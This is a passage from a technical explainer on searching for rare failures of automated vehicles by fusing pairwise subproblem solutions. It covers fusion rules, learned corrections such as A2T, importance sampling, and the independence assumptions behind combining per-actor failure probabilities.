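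Under the maximum, disturbing car 1 helps the search only if the disturbance raises v₁ above 0.05. The search therefore concentrates on the most dangerous car and lets the others behave normally. This may be enough to find one likely failure, but it is a drawback when sampling the whole distribution over failures, because car 1 accounts for two sevenths of the summed probability and should get a corresponding share of the search.

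### Fusing values or fusing disturbances

The calculations above fuse values. According to the survey, an engineer can also fuse the subproblem policies, so that each policy produces a disturbance and the fusion rule combines them. In practice, the two methods differ mainly in the number of simulator steps.

To fuse values, the search has to know which state each joint disturbance leads to. In the left-turn scene, that means 2,401 trial steps of the full simulator at every time step, each followed by four table lookups. A 19-step run would take about 46,000 trial steps. The left-turn study by Corso and colleagues fused values with learned weights instead of a fixed rule, but it let only one car deviate at a time, which reduces the total to 532. Fusing values takes little computation for a planner that controls a single vehicle. With five possible turns and seven intruders, an aircraft in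 the study by Roux and colleagues needs only 35 lookups per decision. For a planner that controls several agents, the computation grows as it does in a failure search, and Bouton and colleagues note that such a planner may need an efficient way to search for the best joint action.

Fusing disturbances avoids the trial steps. The engineer computes each pair's policy from vᵢ in the same way as π from v, and can store it as seven probabilities for each of the 810,000 states. For four pairs, this takes about 180 megabytes. At each time step, the search reads at most 28 of these probabilities, draws the disturbances and advances the full simulator once.

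The obvious way to combine the policies is to let every actor draw from its own at the same time. If the nominal model treats the actors as independent, and each pair's next state depends only on its own actor's disturbance, then for two actors the probability of joint disturbance x is

p(x | s) × v₁(s′⁽¹⁾) v₂(s′⁽²⁾) / [v₁(s⁽¹⁾) v₂(s⁽²⁾)].

This is the same as fusing the values by their product v₁v₂, which is the probability that *both* cars hit the ego vehicle. In the example, it raises the odds of both cars speeding up by a factor of four, compared with about two under the other rules. The search adds disturbances that are not needed for a single collision, so the failures it finds are less likely than they could be.

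It is better to pick one actor at each step, with probability proportional to its vᵢ, and let only that actor draw from its own policy while the others follow the nominal model. In the example, the search would pick car 1 at 29% of such steps and car 2 at 71%. Under the same two assumptions, the probability of joint disturbance x becomes

p(x | s) × [v₁(s′⁽¹⁾) + v₂(s′⁽²⁾)] / [v₁(s⁽¹⁾) + v₂(s⁽²⁾)],

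which is exactly the policy that the sum rule gives. The search gets the benefit of fusing values by the sum without trying all 2,401 options, and the other cars can still deviate by chance in the same step.

Solving for each car separately saves computation but misses interactions that arise when the ego vehicle responds to several cars at once. For example, if it brakes for car 2, its position relative to car 1 also changes, which the stored policy for car 1 does not take into account. Fusing values captures this effect one step ahead, because the search looks up each vᵢ in the state that the full simulation reaches.

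## Learning a correction from the full simulation

Runs of the full simulation show how the ego vehicle behaves when it has to deal with several cars at once, which the pairwise solutions leave out. Even a modest number of these runs may reveal where the fused estimate is wrong and by how much. A *learned correction* is an extra term, or a set of weights, that an engineer fits to these runs to adjust the fused estimate.

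### Adding a correction term

Bouton and colleagues took their design from *multi-fidelity optimisation*, in which engineers have a cheap, rough model and an expensive, accurate one, and fit the difference between the two. The fused utilities serve as the rough model. The accurate one is the unknown optimal Q-function of the full problem:

Q*(s, a) ≈ Σᵢ Qᵢ(sᵢ, a) + δ(s, a; θ).

The correction δ is a neural network with parameters θ, and it takes the whole state as input. The minimum, or any other approximate value function, can replace the sum.

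Nobody knows Q*, so there are no examples of the difference to fit. The team instead trains δ by deep Q-learning, which compares each estimate with a slightly better informed one from a step later. Write Q_lo for the fused estimate. When the system takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in s′, the error is

e = r + γ maxₐ′ [Q_lo(s′, a′) + δ(s′, a′; θ⁻)] − [Q_lo(s, a) + δ(s, a; θ)].

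Here γ is the discount factor, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the parameters that stays fixed for a while to keep the learning stable. The parameters then change by

θ ← θ + α e ∇δ(s, a; θ),

where α is a small step size and ∇δ is the gradient of δ with respect to θ. A positive e means that the combined estimate was too low, and the update raises it. (The paper prints a minus sign before α, which would push the estimate the wrong way. Its rule for ordinary deep Q-learning has the plus.)

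Only δ changes during this training and the subproblem networks stay frozen, so how much δ has to learn depends on the quality of the fusion. If Q_lo is optimal, δ only has to output zero, and if Q_lo is random, learning δ is as hard as solving the full problem from scratch. Bouton and colleagues do not guarantee that training converges. They also warn that δ starts with random values, so it can make the system worse early in training, and that it may get stuck in a local optimum.

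### Ten boats and a crosswalk

The first test is a fishery with ten boats, adapted from Russell and Zimdars. Each season, a commissioner lets each boat catch 10%, 30%, 50% or all of the fish in its region. The remaining fish breed and spread over all ten regions, so a boat that empties its own region reduces every boat's future catch. There are 4¹⁰ joint actions, or about a million, which is too many for ordinary deep Q-learning.

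The team solved a one-boat problem with a tenth of the fish and added up the resulting utilities for the ten boats. For each boat, it then trained a correction network that takes the fish counts of all ten regions and outputs a correction for each of the boat's four options. The main competitor was a decomposed form of deep Q-learning, which also has one network per boat and uses all ten counts, but doesn't start from the one-boat solution. Both methods used 160,000 training samples. For the corrected policy, 100,000 of these went to the one-boat problem and 60,000 to the corrections.

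| Policy | Average score in 100 simulations |
|---|---|
| Every boat always takes 10% | 8.47 |
| Every boat always takes 30% | 12.47 |
| Sum of one-boat utilities | 12.62 |
| Decomposed deep Q-learning | 13.7 |
| Sum with correction | 13.9 |

The plain sum hardly improves on telling every boat to take 30%. The correction adds about 1.3 points, but it only slightly outperforms decomposed deep Q-learning. Some of the gain may come from information that the one-boat network lacks, because that network receives only its own region's fish count. Pairwise tables also lack information, since they leave out the other cars.

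Having one correction per boat also means that choosing actions takes little computation. Each correction depends on the full state but on only one boat's action, so the commissioner can pick the best action for each boat separately. A failure search could likewise pick each car's disturbance separately instead of comparing 2,401 joint disturbances, but it could not correct for effects that occur only when two cars' disturbances combine in the same step.

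The second test is closer to driving. A car approaches a crosswalk that an obstacle partly hides, with up to ten pedestrians around. It earns +1 for getting past, −1 for a collision and nothing if it takes longer than 20 seconds. Every method had a million training samples. For the corrected policies, half went to a one-pedestrian problem and half to the correction. The team trained each method with many settings and compared the fastest policies that had no collision in 1,000 simulations.

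| Method | Time to cross, uncorrected | Time to cross, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 10.06 s | 9.84 s |
| Minimum of utilities | 9.65 s | 8.38 s |
| Deep Q-learning on the full problem | 10.70 s | – |

Both corrections help, but they are incomplete. The full problem has only one optimal Q-function, so two perfect corrections would give the same crossing time whichever fusion rule they started from. After half a million training samples, the corrected policies' crossing times still differed by 1.46 seconds, so the choice of fusion rule still mattered.

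The evidence on safety is weaker than the evidence on speed. A policy that crashed as often as the ego vehicle does in the five-car left turn would have a one-in-three chance of completing 1,000 runs without a collision. Picking the fastest collision-free policy from many candidates makes it more likely that the chosen policy avoided collisions by luck.

### Weights that depend on the state

The left-turn study by Corso and colleagues uses another design, *A2T*, short for "attend, adapt and transfer". Rajendran, Khapra and colleagues developed it in *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* (2015) for a learner that already has solutions to several old tasks and faces a new one. The old solutions stay fixed, and a *base network* learns the new task from scratch. An *attention network* takes the current state and gives each solution, including the base network's, a weight between 0 and 1, with the weights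 adding up to 1.

One of their tests used the video game Pong, in which scores range from −21 to 21. They trained one player with the upper part of its side of the screen blacked out and another with the lower part hidden. On the full screen, these players scored 9.2 and 8. An attention network that shifted its weight between the two according to the ball's position scored 17.2 after 250,000 frames of training. In a road scene, the attention network might similarly put its weight on whichever car is about to reach the junction.

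Corso and colleagues apply the formula to failure probabilities:

ṽ(s) = w₀(s) v_base(s) + Σᵢ wᵢ(s) vᵢ(s⁽ⁱ⁾).

The base network has two hidden layers of 32 units each and a sigmoid output, which keeps v_base between 0 and 1. The attention network has one hidden layer of 32 units and a softmax output, so its weights are positive and sum to one. If the input is the 20 variables that describe the five vehicles, the two networks have about 2,600 parameters in total.

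In each round of training, the algorithm runs the full simulation, choosing disturbances with the policy π and using the current ṽ in place of v. For each state s in a run, it computes a return G(s), which is zero if the run ends safely. If the run ends in a failure, G(s) is the product of p(x | s)/π(x | s) over the remaining steps. The algorithm then adjusts both networks to reduce the mean squared difference between ṽ(s) and G(s), and uses the new ṽ in the next round.

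For a failing run, G is the usual importance-sampling weight, so the average of G over runs from a state is that state's true failure probability. The weighting can also make the training data much less noisy. In the earlier example, the state had v(s) = 0.001476, and the failure probability was 0.5 after a major speed-up and 0.001 after no disturbance. Under the nominal model, about one run in 680 from this state would return 1, and the rest would return 0. Under an exact π, a run that starts with the speed-up has a first factor of 0.001/0.339 = 0.00295, and its later factors multiply to 0.5. A run that starts without a disturbance has a first factor of 0.976/0.661 = 1.476, and its later factors multiply to 0.001. Both returns are 0.001476. As ṽ gets closer to v, more of the training runs therefore fail, and their returns vary less.

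However, squared error is not quite the right loss for the search, because π depends on ratios. Estimating 0.6 when the true value is 0.5 gives a squared error of 0.01 and makes the search favour a state by a factor of 1.2 too much. Estimating 0.01 when the true value is 0.001 gives a squared error of less than 0.0001, but makes the search favour a state by a factor of ten too much. Training therefore mostly improves the estimates for states just before a crash, although the search also has to choose well much earlier. Fitting the logarithm instead is not straightforward, because many returns are zero.

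In the original A2T, Rajendran and colleagues train the base network with its own loss, as if it alone had chosen every action, so it learns even where its weight is low. Corso and colleagues instead describe a single loss for the whole model, which makes each update to the base network proportional to w₀(s). Where the attention network gives most of the weight to the tables, the base network hardly learns. The separate loss has a different problem. In some of the experiments by Rajendran and colleagues, the base network came to imitate the whole combination and received a high weight in almost every state. Weights like these would not show which car mattered, so they could not be used to identify the causes of failures, as Corso and colleagues hope to do.

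In their later survey, Corso and colleagues describe the left-turn work as adding a learned correction δ to the output of a fixed fusion rule. This is the design of Bouton and colleagues, trained on the weighted returns. The original paper's formula, network diagram and layer sizes are all for the attention network, so its results are evidence for attention weights, not for an additive correction.

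### The five-vehicle experiment

In the full left-turn scene, two cars approach from the left and two from the right. Normally, the leading car on the right turns off, the other three go straight on, and the ego vehicle waits for all four before turning. In the study's sample failure, the last car on the left switches on its turn signal but continues straight through the junction. The ego vehicle relies on the signal, pulls out too early and is hit.

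| Method | Failure rate | Log-likelihood of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 0.0011 ± 0.0003 | −0.437 ± 0.069 |
| Uniform importance sampling | 0.033 ± 0.002 | −7.374 ± 0.079 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.0027 ± 0.0005 | −0.436 ± 0.041 |
| Pairwise tables with A2T | 0.222 ± 0.004 | −0.947 ± 0.145 |

The combined method finds failures about 200 times as often as Monte Carlo, 80 times as often as the cross-entropy method and seven times as often as uniform sampling. Its failure rate with five cars is even higher than the 0.167 that dynamic programming achieved with two, although failures are much rarer with five cars. This may be because the two-car search used its interpolated table without correction, whereas training on the full simulation can also repair some errors in the tables.

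The failures the search finds are less likely than those Monte Carlo finds. If the log-likelihoods are averages per step and a typical failure takes 19 steps, like the sample one, the difference totals about 9.7. Two additional medium speed-ups or slowdowns would lower the log-likelihood by roughly that much. The search adds some disturbances that the collision probably does not need, but far fewer than uniform sampling does.

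The comparison with learning from scratch in Corso's thesis supports using the tables, but it does not show how much of the success comes from the learned weights. The experiment did not test a fixed fusion rule, such as the sum or the maximum, on the same four tables. Such a rule would have needed no training on the full scene, and might have reached a failure rate of 0.05 or of 0.20. Bouton and colleagues made this comparison in their planning problems and found that learning shortened crossing times by 2% to 13%.

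The study also doesn't report how many actors each failure needed. In the sample failure, one car's misleading signal may have been enough. If one car was also enough in most of the other failures, the high failure rate would be weak evidence that the correction had learned any interactions between cars.

### An average cannot exceed its largest term

The attention weights add up to one, so ṽ(s) is a weighted average and can never be higher than the largest of v_base and the vᵢ. If four cars each have vᵢ = 0.05, the true failure probability may be as high as 0.20, but the estimate can reach 0.20 only if v_base is at least that high.

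A shortfall by the same factor everywhere would not affect the search, but this one varies. The estimate can be correct when a single car is dangerous and four times too low when four cars are equally dangerous. Unless the base network corrects for this, the search will be biased away from states in which several cars each pose a moderate risk.

A state where every vᵢ is zero is worse, because the formula reduces to w₀(s) v_base(s) and only the base network can indicate danger. This happens when the ego vehicle would be safe with any one of the cars but not with all of them. The base network can represent the danger, since it can output any value between 0 and 1, but it has to learn to do so from scratch in the full scene, which factoring was meant to avoid.

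An additive correction has no such ceiling, so it can represent risks that add up. It has the same difficulty in the all-zero state, where δ has to supply the entire estimate. The corrected value can also fall below zero, but a search cannot choose a disturbance with negative probability. A small positive minimum is safer than clipping negative values to zero, which would stop the search from entering those states. The attention network already keeps its estimates above zero, because softmax and sigmoid outputs are never exactly zero.

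Corso and Kochenderfer loosened the restriction on averages when they used A2T to test successive versions of a system. They added two learned linear transformations to each old solution, one that changes the state before it enters the old network and one that changes the values that come out. The second can increase a value beyond its original size. If it is purely linear, it cannot change values that are all zero, but the first might help there by changing the state so that a car appears closer than it is.

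The results suggest that plain A2T works best when the old solutions nearly fit the new problem. For a car whose blind spot shrank from version to version, it sometimes cut training steps by more than a factor of ten. On a series of grid worlds with different layouts, plain A2T needed more steps than starting from scratch, while the version with transformations needed up to 50% fewer. A pairwise table for the left-turn scene resembles the blind-spot example when the other cars are far away, and the grid worlds when those cars change what the ego vehicle does.

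### Failures that the training runs never reach

A correction learns about danger only from runs that end in failure. If no run has reached a certain kind of failure, every return from the states that lead to it is zero, and training lowers the estimate there. The search then uses the lower estimate to choose disturbances for the next round of runs, so it visits those states even less often. Suppose one kind of failure occurs in one ordinary run in a million and nothing in the tables indicates it. If the search is no more likely than ordinary traffic to cause it, 10,000 training runs have a 1% chance of including at least one example.

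The networks' starting values affect the first training runs. With typical random parameters, the five weights would each be about 0.2 and v_base would be about 0.5. If two of the cars have failure probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05 and the other two have zero, ṽ starts at 0.2 × 0.57 = 0.114. A speed-up that doubles the first car's value raises ṽ to 0.118, an increase of 3.5%, whereas the plain mean of the tables would rise by 29%. The first runs would therefore be close to ordinary Monte Carlo, even though the tables already hold useful information. An engineer could avoid this by setting the base network's initial output close to zero.

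The cross-entropy method has a similar problem, as Corso and colleagues explain in their survey. If none of its samples fail, the estimated failure probability is zero and the method may not converge. The usual remedy is to start with a looser definition of failure, one that perhaps the worst 1% to 20% of runs meet, and then tighten it. A correction could also learn from near misses first, but the engineer would then have to define a miss distance, which wasn't necessary with dynamic programming.

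*Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) points out that importance sampling can miss less likely kinds of failure even after finding others.

*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) shows this happening. In its tests, an automated car overtakes two others, and the search controls the acceleration of those two. The search gets its crash probabilities from a *surrogate*, a driving model that stands in for the car under test. When the surrogate drove more cautiously than the car under test, the estimated crash rate did not converge to the true one, because the search was omitting critical situations. Giving equal weight to three surrogates solved the problem for all three cars tested. Learning the weights then cut the number of tests by a further 22% to 38%. For one car,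 ordinary simulation needed 123 million tests, equal weights needed 4.5 million and learned weights needed 2.8 million.

These weights also add up to one, but they are the same in every state, and there is no base network. The learning rule ignores any state in which all the surrogates give a crash probability of zero, so the convergence proof relies on the assumption that no such state is dangerous. This assumption is reasonable for a diverse set of surrogates, since one of them will probably share the real car's weakness. It is much less safe for pairwise tables, because they all leave out the ego vehicle's response to several cars at once.

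The problem also affects published crash rates. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used the same general approach to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving program. It estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, about 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver. The true rate could be even higher if the search rarely visited some kinds of dangerous situation.

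One protection is to choose some of the tests at random. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* draws a fraction ε of its test states from the nominal distribution and the rest from states that a surrogate predicts are dangerous. With unlimited testing, this reaches every kind of failure that can occur, but it may take a long time. For ε = 0.1, a failure that occurs once in a million ordinary runs would take ten million tests to find on average if the surrogate's predictions don't point to it.

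The mixture's more immediate benefit is that it limits the weights in importance sampling. If a search chooses at the start of each run between the nominal model, with probability ε, and the learned policy, every disturbance sequence has at least ε times its nominal probability, so no importance weight can exceed 1/ε, or ten in this example. Without the mixture, a single unexpected failure could have a weight in the thousands and dominate the estimate.

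### Correcting the result instead of the search

Some recent work on testing corrects only the final average, which is easier than correcting the estimate in every state. *Sim2Val* (2025) uses a *control variate*, a cheap quantity that tends to rise and fall with the expensive one. It starts with a set of scenarios that have both a cheap measurement and an expensive one, and uses part of this set to learn a function f that predicts the expensive measurement F. In its standard form, the estimate is then

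average of f over many cheap samples + average of (F − f) over the paired samples not used for fitting.

If f is a poor predictor, the second average corrects for this, so the estimate is still right on average but noisier. For a factored search, f could be the fused failure probability at the start of a run, which takes only four table lookups, and F could be 1 if the full run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

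This would help less with rare failures than with ordinary measurements. *X4Val* (2026), for example, estimates how far a simulated car strays from a recorded path within three seconds. Its control variate is the error in the car's planned path, which does not require the full simulation. The two distances are correlated, so using the planned-path error removes much of the noise. A collision either happens or does not, and knowing that its probability was 0.001 barely helps predict which runs will crash. In the left-turn scene, 10,000 ordinary runs would produce about 11 collisions, with a standard error of about three. Subtracting the fused estimate would barely reduce that error, so the engineer would still need importance sampling to produce more failures.

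Engineers can also run the full simulation less often by skipping scenarios whose outcome seems clear. *SimFusion* (2026) uses such a method as a baseline. A surrogate trained on a detailed simulator predicts the result of each scenario, with a margin based on its average error on a validation set. If the whole range within that margin lies on the "pass" side or the "fail" side, the prediction is accepted. Otherwise, the detailed simulator runs the scenario. This would be risky with a factored estimate as the surrogate, because a few coordinated failures would hardly change the average error, even if the validation set included them. The surrogate could then pass scenarios that contain such failures, and the full simulation that would have exposed the mistake would never run.

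## What must be independent for the combination to be right

Under some conditions, the fused estimate is exactly right and needs no correction. Bouton and colleagues warn that decomposition methods rely on "strong assumptions of independence between the local tasks". In a failure search, that phrase covers four different assumptions, and a scene can satisfy some of them while breaking others:

- *Independent disturbances*: the nominal model draws each actor's disturbance separately, so p(x | s) = p₁(x₁ | s) × … × p_M(x_M | s).
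- *Non-interacting actors*: no actor's motion or disturbance probabilities depend on another actor, so removing one leaves the behaviour of the rest unchanged.
- *Separable failures*: in every failing run, the disturbances of a single actor are enough to cause the failure.
- *Separate responses*: the system under test responds to each actor as if the others were absent.

### The case where the product rule is exact

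Taken literally, the assumption of separate responses requires a system whose path does not depend on the actors at all, such as a shuttle that keeps to a fixed timetable and never brakes for them. This is because the system under test can follow only one path in the full scene. Suppose a car's path in that scene is the same as it would be with actor 1 alone, and also the same as with actor 2 alone. Actor 1's disturbances then cannot affect the path, because they are missing from the scene with actor 2 alone, and the same reasoning applies to actor 2's disturbances.

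For such a system, let Fᵢ be the event that actor i's disturbances cause a failure at some point in the run. The path is fixed and the actors do not interact, so Fᵢ depends only on actor i's own sequence of disturbances. Its probability is therefore the same in the full scene as in the pairwise subproblem, namely vᵢ. Because failures are separable, the run ends safely exactly when none of the Fᵢ happens. Because the disturbances are independent, the probabilities multiply:

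1 − v = (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) … (1 − v_M).

This is the product rule. As for any set of events, the probability that at least one Fᵢ happens lies between the largest vᵢ and their sum:

max vᵢ ≤ v ≤ v₁ + v₂ + … + v_M.

The product rule requires only that each actor's whole sequence of disturbances be independent of every other actor's. Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances are independent across time, but the derivation allows one actor's disturbances to depend on each other over time.

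### Disturbances with a shared cause

Weather can make disturbances dependent. Suppose it rains 10% of the time, and each driver brakes hard in a given time step with probability 0.001 in dry weather and 0.01 in rain. Averaged over the weather, this probability is 0.0019. If two drivers were independent overall, both would brake hard in the same step with probability 0.0019² = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. If they are independent only once the weather is fixed, the probability is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.01² = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, about three times as high.

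An engineer can fix this by recording the weather in the state s. Given the weather, the drivers are independent again, so the product rule can be applied to dry and wet scenes separately and the results averaged. Averaging each vᵢ over the weather before fusing would bring the error back. A random slip by the system under test is also a shared cause, because a slow start at a junction exposes the car to every approaching vehicle.

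If independence of the disturbances is the only assumption that fails, the error is limited. Both bounds still hold, because neither assumes independence. When failures are rare, the product rule gives almost the same answer as the sum, so it can be only slightly too low, and it can be too high by at most a factor equal to the number of actors. Dependence matters much more for a coordinated failure, because its probability depends directly on how often the disturbances coincide.

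Shared software is harder to deal with than weather, because nobody knows in advance which situations it will mishandle. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measures how often two AI agents fail on the same task. The association was weakest between agents that ran models from different vendors and never saw each other's output, but even then the odds of one agent failing were about 18 times as high when the other had failed. For two copies of the same model working in sequence, the figure was about 784, though some of that may come from the first agent handing bad work to the second. Task difficulty presumably explains part of the association between different vendors' models. Approaching cars also share conditions such as low sun, which can dazzle their cameras whichever company wrote the software.

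Reliability engineers have models for this kind of dependence, because a backup pump is of little use if the same fault stops both pumps. They call such events *common-cause failures*. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe the alpha-factor model as one of the most widely adopted. For a group of m similar components, it uses the ratios

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_m),

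where nₖ is the number of failure events in which exactly k components failed. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model*, give an α₂ of 0.0107 for motor-driven pumps in nuclear plants. Among pump failures with an environmental cause, it is 0.0347.

Applying the pump figure to drivers shows how much a small dependence can matter, though there is no reason to expect drivers to behave like pumps. Out of 1,000 hard-braking events in a two-car scene, about 989 would involve one car and 11 would involve both. About 2% of each car's hard braking would then coincide with the other's. If each car brakes hard with probability 0.001 per step, both would brake hard in the same step with probability 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, about 20 times the 10⁻⁶ that independence implies. The log-likelihood of this joint disturbance would rise from −13.8 to −10.8,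 so a search that assumes independence would rank failures that include this disturbance too low.

The alpha-factor model counts how many components fail without recording which ones. This suits identical pumps better than cars, because two cars in a queue are more likely to brake together than two cars coming from opposite directions. The model also needs data on rare events. Common-cause failures in the US nuclear database fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, and Ma and colleagues expect this decline to make estimation harder.

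Testing for dependence between rare disturbances on the road would also take a lot of data. If each driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of braking hard in any 0.18-second step, two independent drivers would both brake hard in the same step once in a million steps, or about once in 50 hours of driving near each other. Observing 100 such coincidences would take about 5,000 hours.

Dependence between ordinary actions is easier to measure. In *Trajeglish*, Philion, Peng and Fidler (2023) trained a model to predict the next small movement of each road user in recorded traffic. In every case, it predicted better when it also received the movements that other road users had made in the same time step, but the benefit became much smaller once the model had more than four steps of history. They suggest several reasons for the dependence. Recordings use discrete steps, so a reaction that takes place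 between two steps looks simultaneous. Recordings also usually leave out eye contact and turn signals, and they may start after the event that the drivers are reacting to. The researchers consider these effects weak in general but potentially important in rare cases, which are the ones a failure search is meant to find.

Adaptive stress testing has a related problem, because it needs a probability model for the actions of all the agents. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023) argue in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* that specifying this model may be infeasible if the actions are discrete and the agents depend on each other. For continuous actions, testers often substitute the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a set of values is and can account for correlations between them. Discrete actions may have no such substitute. In their highway test, the search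 chose among five actions for each of the eight cars nearest to the ego vehicle, which makes 5⁸ = 390,625 joint actions.

Du and Driggs-Campbell therefore dropped the likelihood from the reward. They replaced it with a mixture of following distance and the output of a classifier trained on people's judgements of which states were dangerous. In failing runs from one of two starting configurations, the ego vehicle broke a set of formal safety rules for a median of 32% of the run, compared with 21% when the reward was based on following distance alone. Dropping the likelihood avoids the need for a joint probability model, but the search no longer favours likely failures over unlikely ones.

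A search can also make the actors' disturbances dependent. Corso and colleagues let only one car deviate per step, so a deviation by one car rules out a deviation by any other in that step. If four cars deviated independently with the study's probabilities, two or more would deviate in the same step in about 0.3% of steps.

### Actors that react to one another

A shared cause differs from a knock-on effect, in which one actor's behaviour changes another's. Ma and colleagues make a similar distinction for digital control systems. They call it an internal common-cause failure when redundant copies of a program fail for the same reason. They recommend including the dependency explicitly in the model of the plant when one digital failure disables several other components.

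Car-following has a knock-on effect because every vehicle in the left-turn study adjusts its speed to the vehicle ahead. The actors therefore interact even if the simulator draws their disturbances independently. Suppose the leading car on the right slows to turn off and holds the car behind it to 20 m/s for four seconds. In the pairwise simulation, the following car has an empty road and continues at 29 m/s. In the full scene, it ends up 36 m further back and reaches the junction about 1.2 seconds, or seven time steps, later.

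Looking up the following car's actual state at each step removes part of this error, but the table's values are still computed as if the car could accelerate freely from there. They also make delays seem rarer than they are, because one slowdown by the leading car delays both cars, whereas in the following car's own subproblem the same delay would require disturbances to that car.

To test for interaction, an engineer can record a run, remove one actor and repeat the run with the same disturbances to the others. The ego vehicle should follow its recorded path in the repeat, because the other actors might react to any change in its motion. Any change in how they move is then due to the missing actor. Some learned traffic simulators make it easy to fix the ego vehicle's path. *INTERACT* (2026), a planning method, overwrites the simulator's output for the ego vehicle with its own path after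 each step, and the simulator then predicts how the surrounding traffic reacts.

The actors cannot interact if the simulator replays recorded traffic, but replay makes them less realistic. In *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) explain that replayed road users appear far too aggressive because they stick to their recorded paths whatever the ego vehicle does. Montali and colleagues consider rule-based drivers, including the intelligent driver model used in the left-turn study, too accommodating.

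### What counts as a separable failure

The assumption of separable failures requires that one vehicle's disturbances be enough to cause the failure. A collision can violate this assumption even though it involves a particular vehicle. The ego vehicle may hit car 2 only because car 1 forced it to swerve, in which case neither car's disturbances are enough on their own. Other safety requirements can break the assumption even if the ego vehicle follows a fixed path. For example, if it must always have a free lane to escape into, a failure may require the cars on both sides to close in.

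For any failing run, the engineer can rerun the full scene once per actor, keeping that actor's disturbances and setting the others to "none". If none of these reruns fails, the failure is coordinated. This check works only on failures the search has already found.

### A responsive car at a junction

An ego vehicle that reacts to traffic can make the product rule wrong even if the other three assumptions hold. Suppose it is about to turn left and needs four seconds to clear the junction. Car 1 approaches from the left and car 2 from the right, so neither follows the other, and their disturbances are independent.

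With car 1 alone, the ego vehicle waits for it to pass. The ego vehicle pulls out too early only if car 1 gives a false turn signal, and the probability of a collision is v₁ = 0.01. With car 2 alone, the ego vehicle turns at once because car 2 is seven seconds away. That leaves a margin of three seconds, so they collide only if car 2 accelerates hard, and the probability of a collision is v₂ = 0.02. The product rule gives a combined collision probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.0298.

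In the full scene, the ego vehicle has to wait for car 1 while car 2 keeps coming. If car 1 passes after two seconds, car 2 is five seconds away and the ego vehicle turns with a margin of only one second. Smaller speed-ups are now enough to cause a collision, and their probability might be 0.10. If car 1 passes after 3.5 seconds instead, car 2 is too close, so the ego vehicle waits for it too and the risk from it disappears.

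| Scene | Risk from car 1 | Risk from car 2 | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise simulations, fused by the product rule | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0298 |
| Both cars, car 1 passes after 2 s | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.109 |
| Both cars, car 1 passes after 3.5 s | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The fused estimate is almost four times too low in one case and three times too high in the other. Both bounds also fail, because 0.109 is above the sum of the pairwise values, 0.03, and 0.01 is below their maximum, 0.02. The formula is correct, since with the risks from the full scene it gives 1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.109. The error comes from v₂, which describes a turn that the ego vehicle does not make when car 1 is there.

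An engineer can test for separate responses by removing one actor, replaying the recorded motion of the others and comparing the ego vehicle's path with the original. The five-car scene needs four extra runs for each recorded run, which does not have to end in a collision. The path can change without changing the risk, so the test shows where the pairwise tables might be wrong but not by how much.

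### Measuring interaction with Sobol indices

Variance decomposition measures how strongly inputs interact. Let Y be a number that the simulator reports at the end of a run, such as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and treat each actor's whole disturbance sequence xᵢ as one input. If the inputs are independent, then

Y = g₀ + Σ gᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …,

where g₀ is the average of Y, and every other term averages to zero over each of its inputs. The variances of these terms add up to the variance of Y. *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, give the shares:

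- first-order index: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | xᵢ]) / Var(Y), the share due to actor i alone;
- total index: Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(Y), the share due to actor i alone or in combination with others.

The difference Tᵢ − Sᵢ measures how much actor i interacts with the rest. Suppose two independent events have probabilities 0.02 and 0.05. Their interaction accounts for 1.4% of the variance if either event is enough for a failure, and 93% if a failure needs both.

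The usual way to estimate the indices is to draw two batches of N runs and create hybrid runs, which take one actor's disturbances from the second batch and everything else from the first. Estimating both sets of indices for M actors takes N(M + 2) runs in total, or 60,000 for four cars and N = 10,000. If failures are as rare as in the left-turn scene, only about 66 of those runs would end in a collision, too few for a reliable estimate.

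A continuous measure makes better use of the runs. The closest distance to one particular car is a better choice than the overall miss distance, which is the minimum over all the cars and so mixes their effects even in the exact case. If the four assumptions hold, the distance to car 1 depends only on car 1's disturbances, so the total indices of the other cars should be zero.

Sobol indices can still miss the error in the junction example. When car 1 passes after two seconds, the interaction accounts for only 0.9% of the variance in failures, although the fused estimate is almost four times too low. Both cars are present in every run, so the indices don't measure the effect of removing one. The engineer can include this effect by adding "absent" to each actor's possible inputs. Even then, the indices are averages over ordinary runs, so a rare coordinated failure would hardly change them.

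### How traffic simulators factor their agents

Engineers increasingly use models trained on recorded traffic to generate the actors' behaviour, and the structure of such a model determines which assumptions it satisfies. Every entry in the Waymo challenge must model the self-driving car separately from its surroundings. Given everything that has happened so far, it must choose the car's next movement independently of the other road users' next movements. This lets an engineer replace the self-driving car's program without changing the traffic model. Entrants may also model each of the other road users separately, but they do not have to.

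Several recent simulators do make that second split. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rollout from Sampling*, give the probability of a joint action as a product over agents:

π(C_t | history) = π(c_t,₁ | history) × … × π(c_t,N | history).

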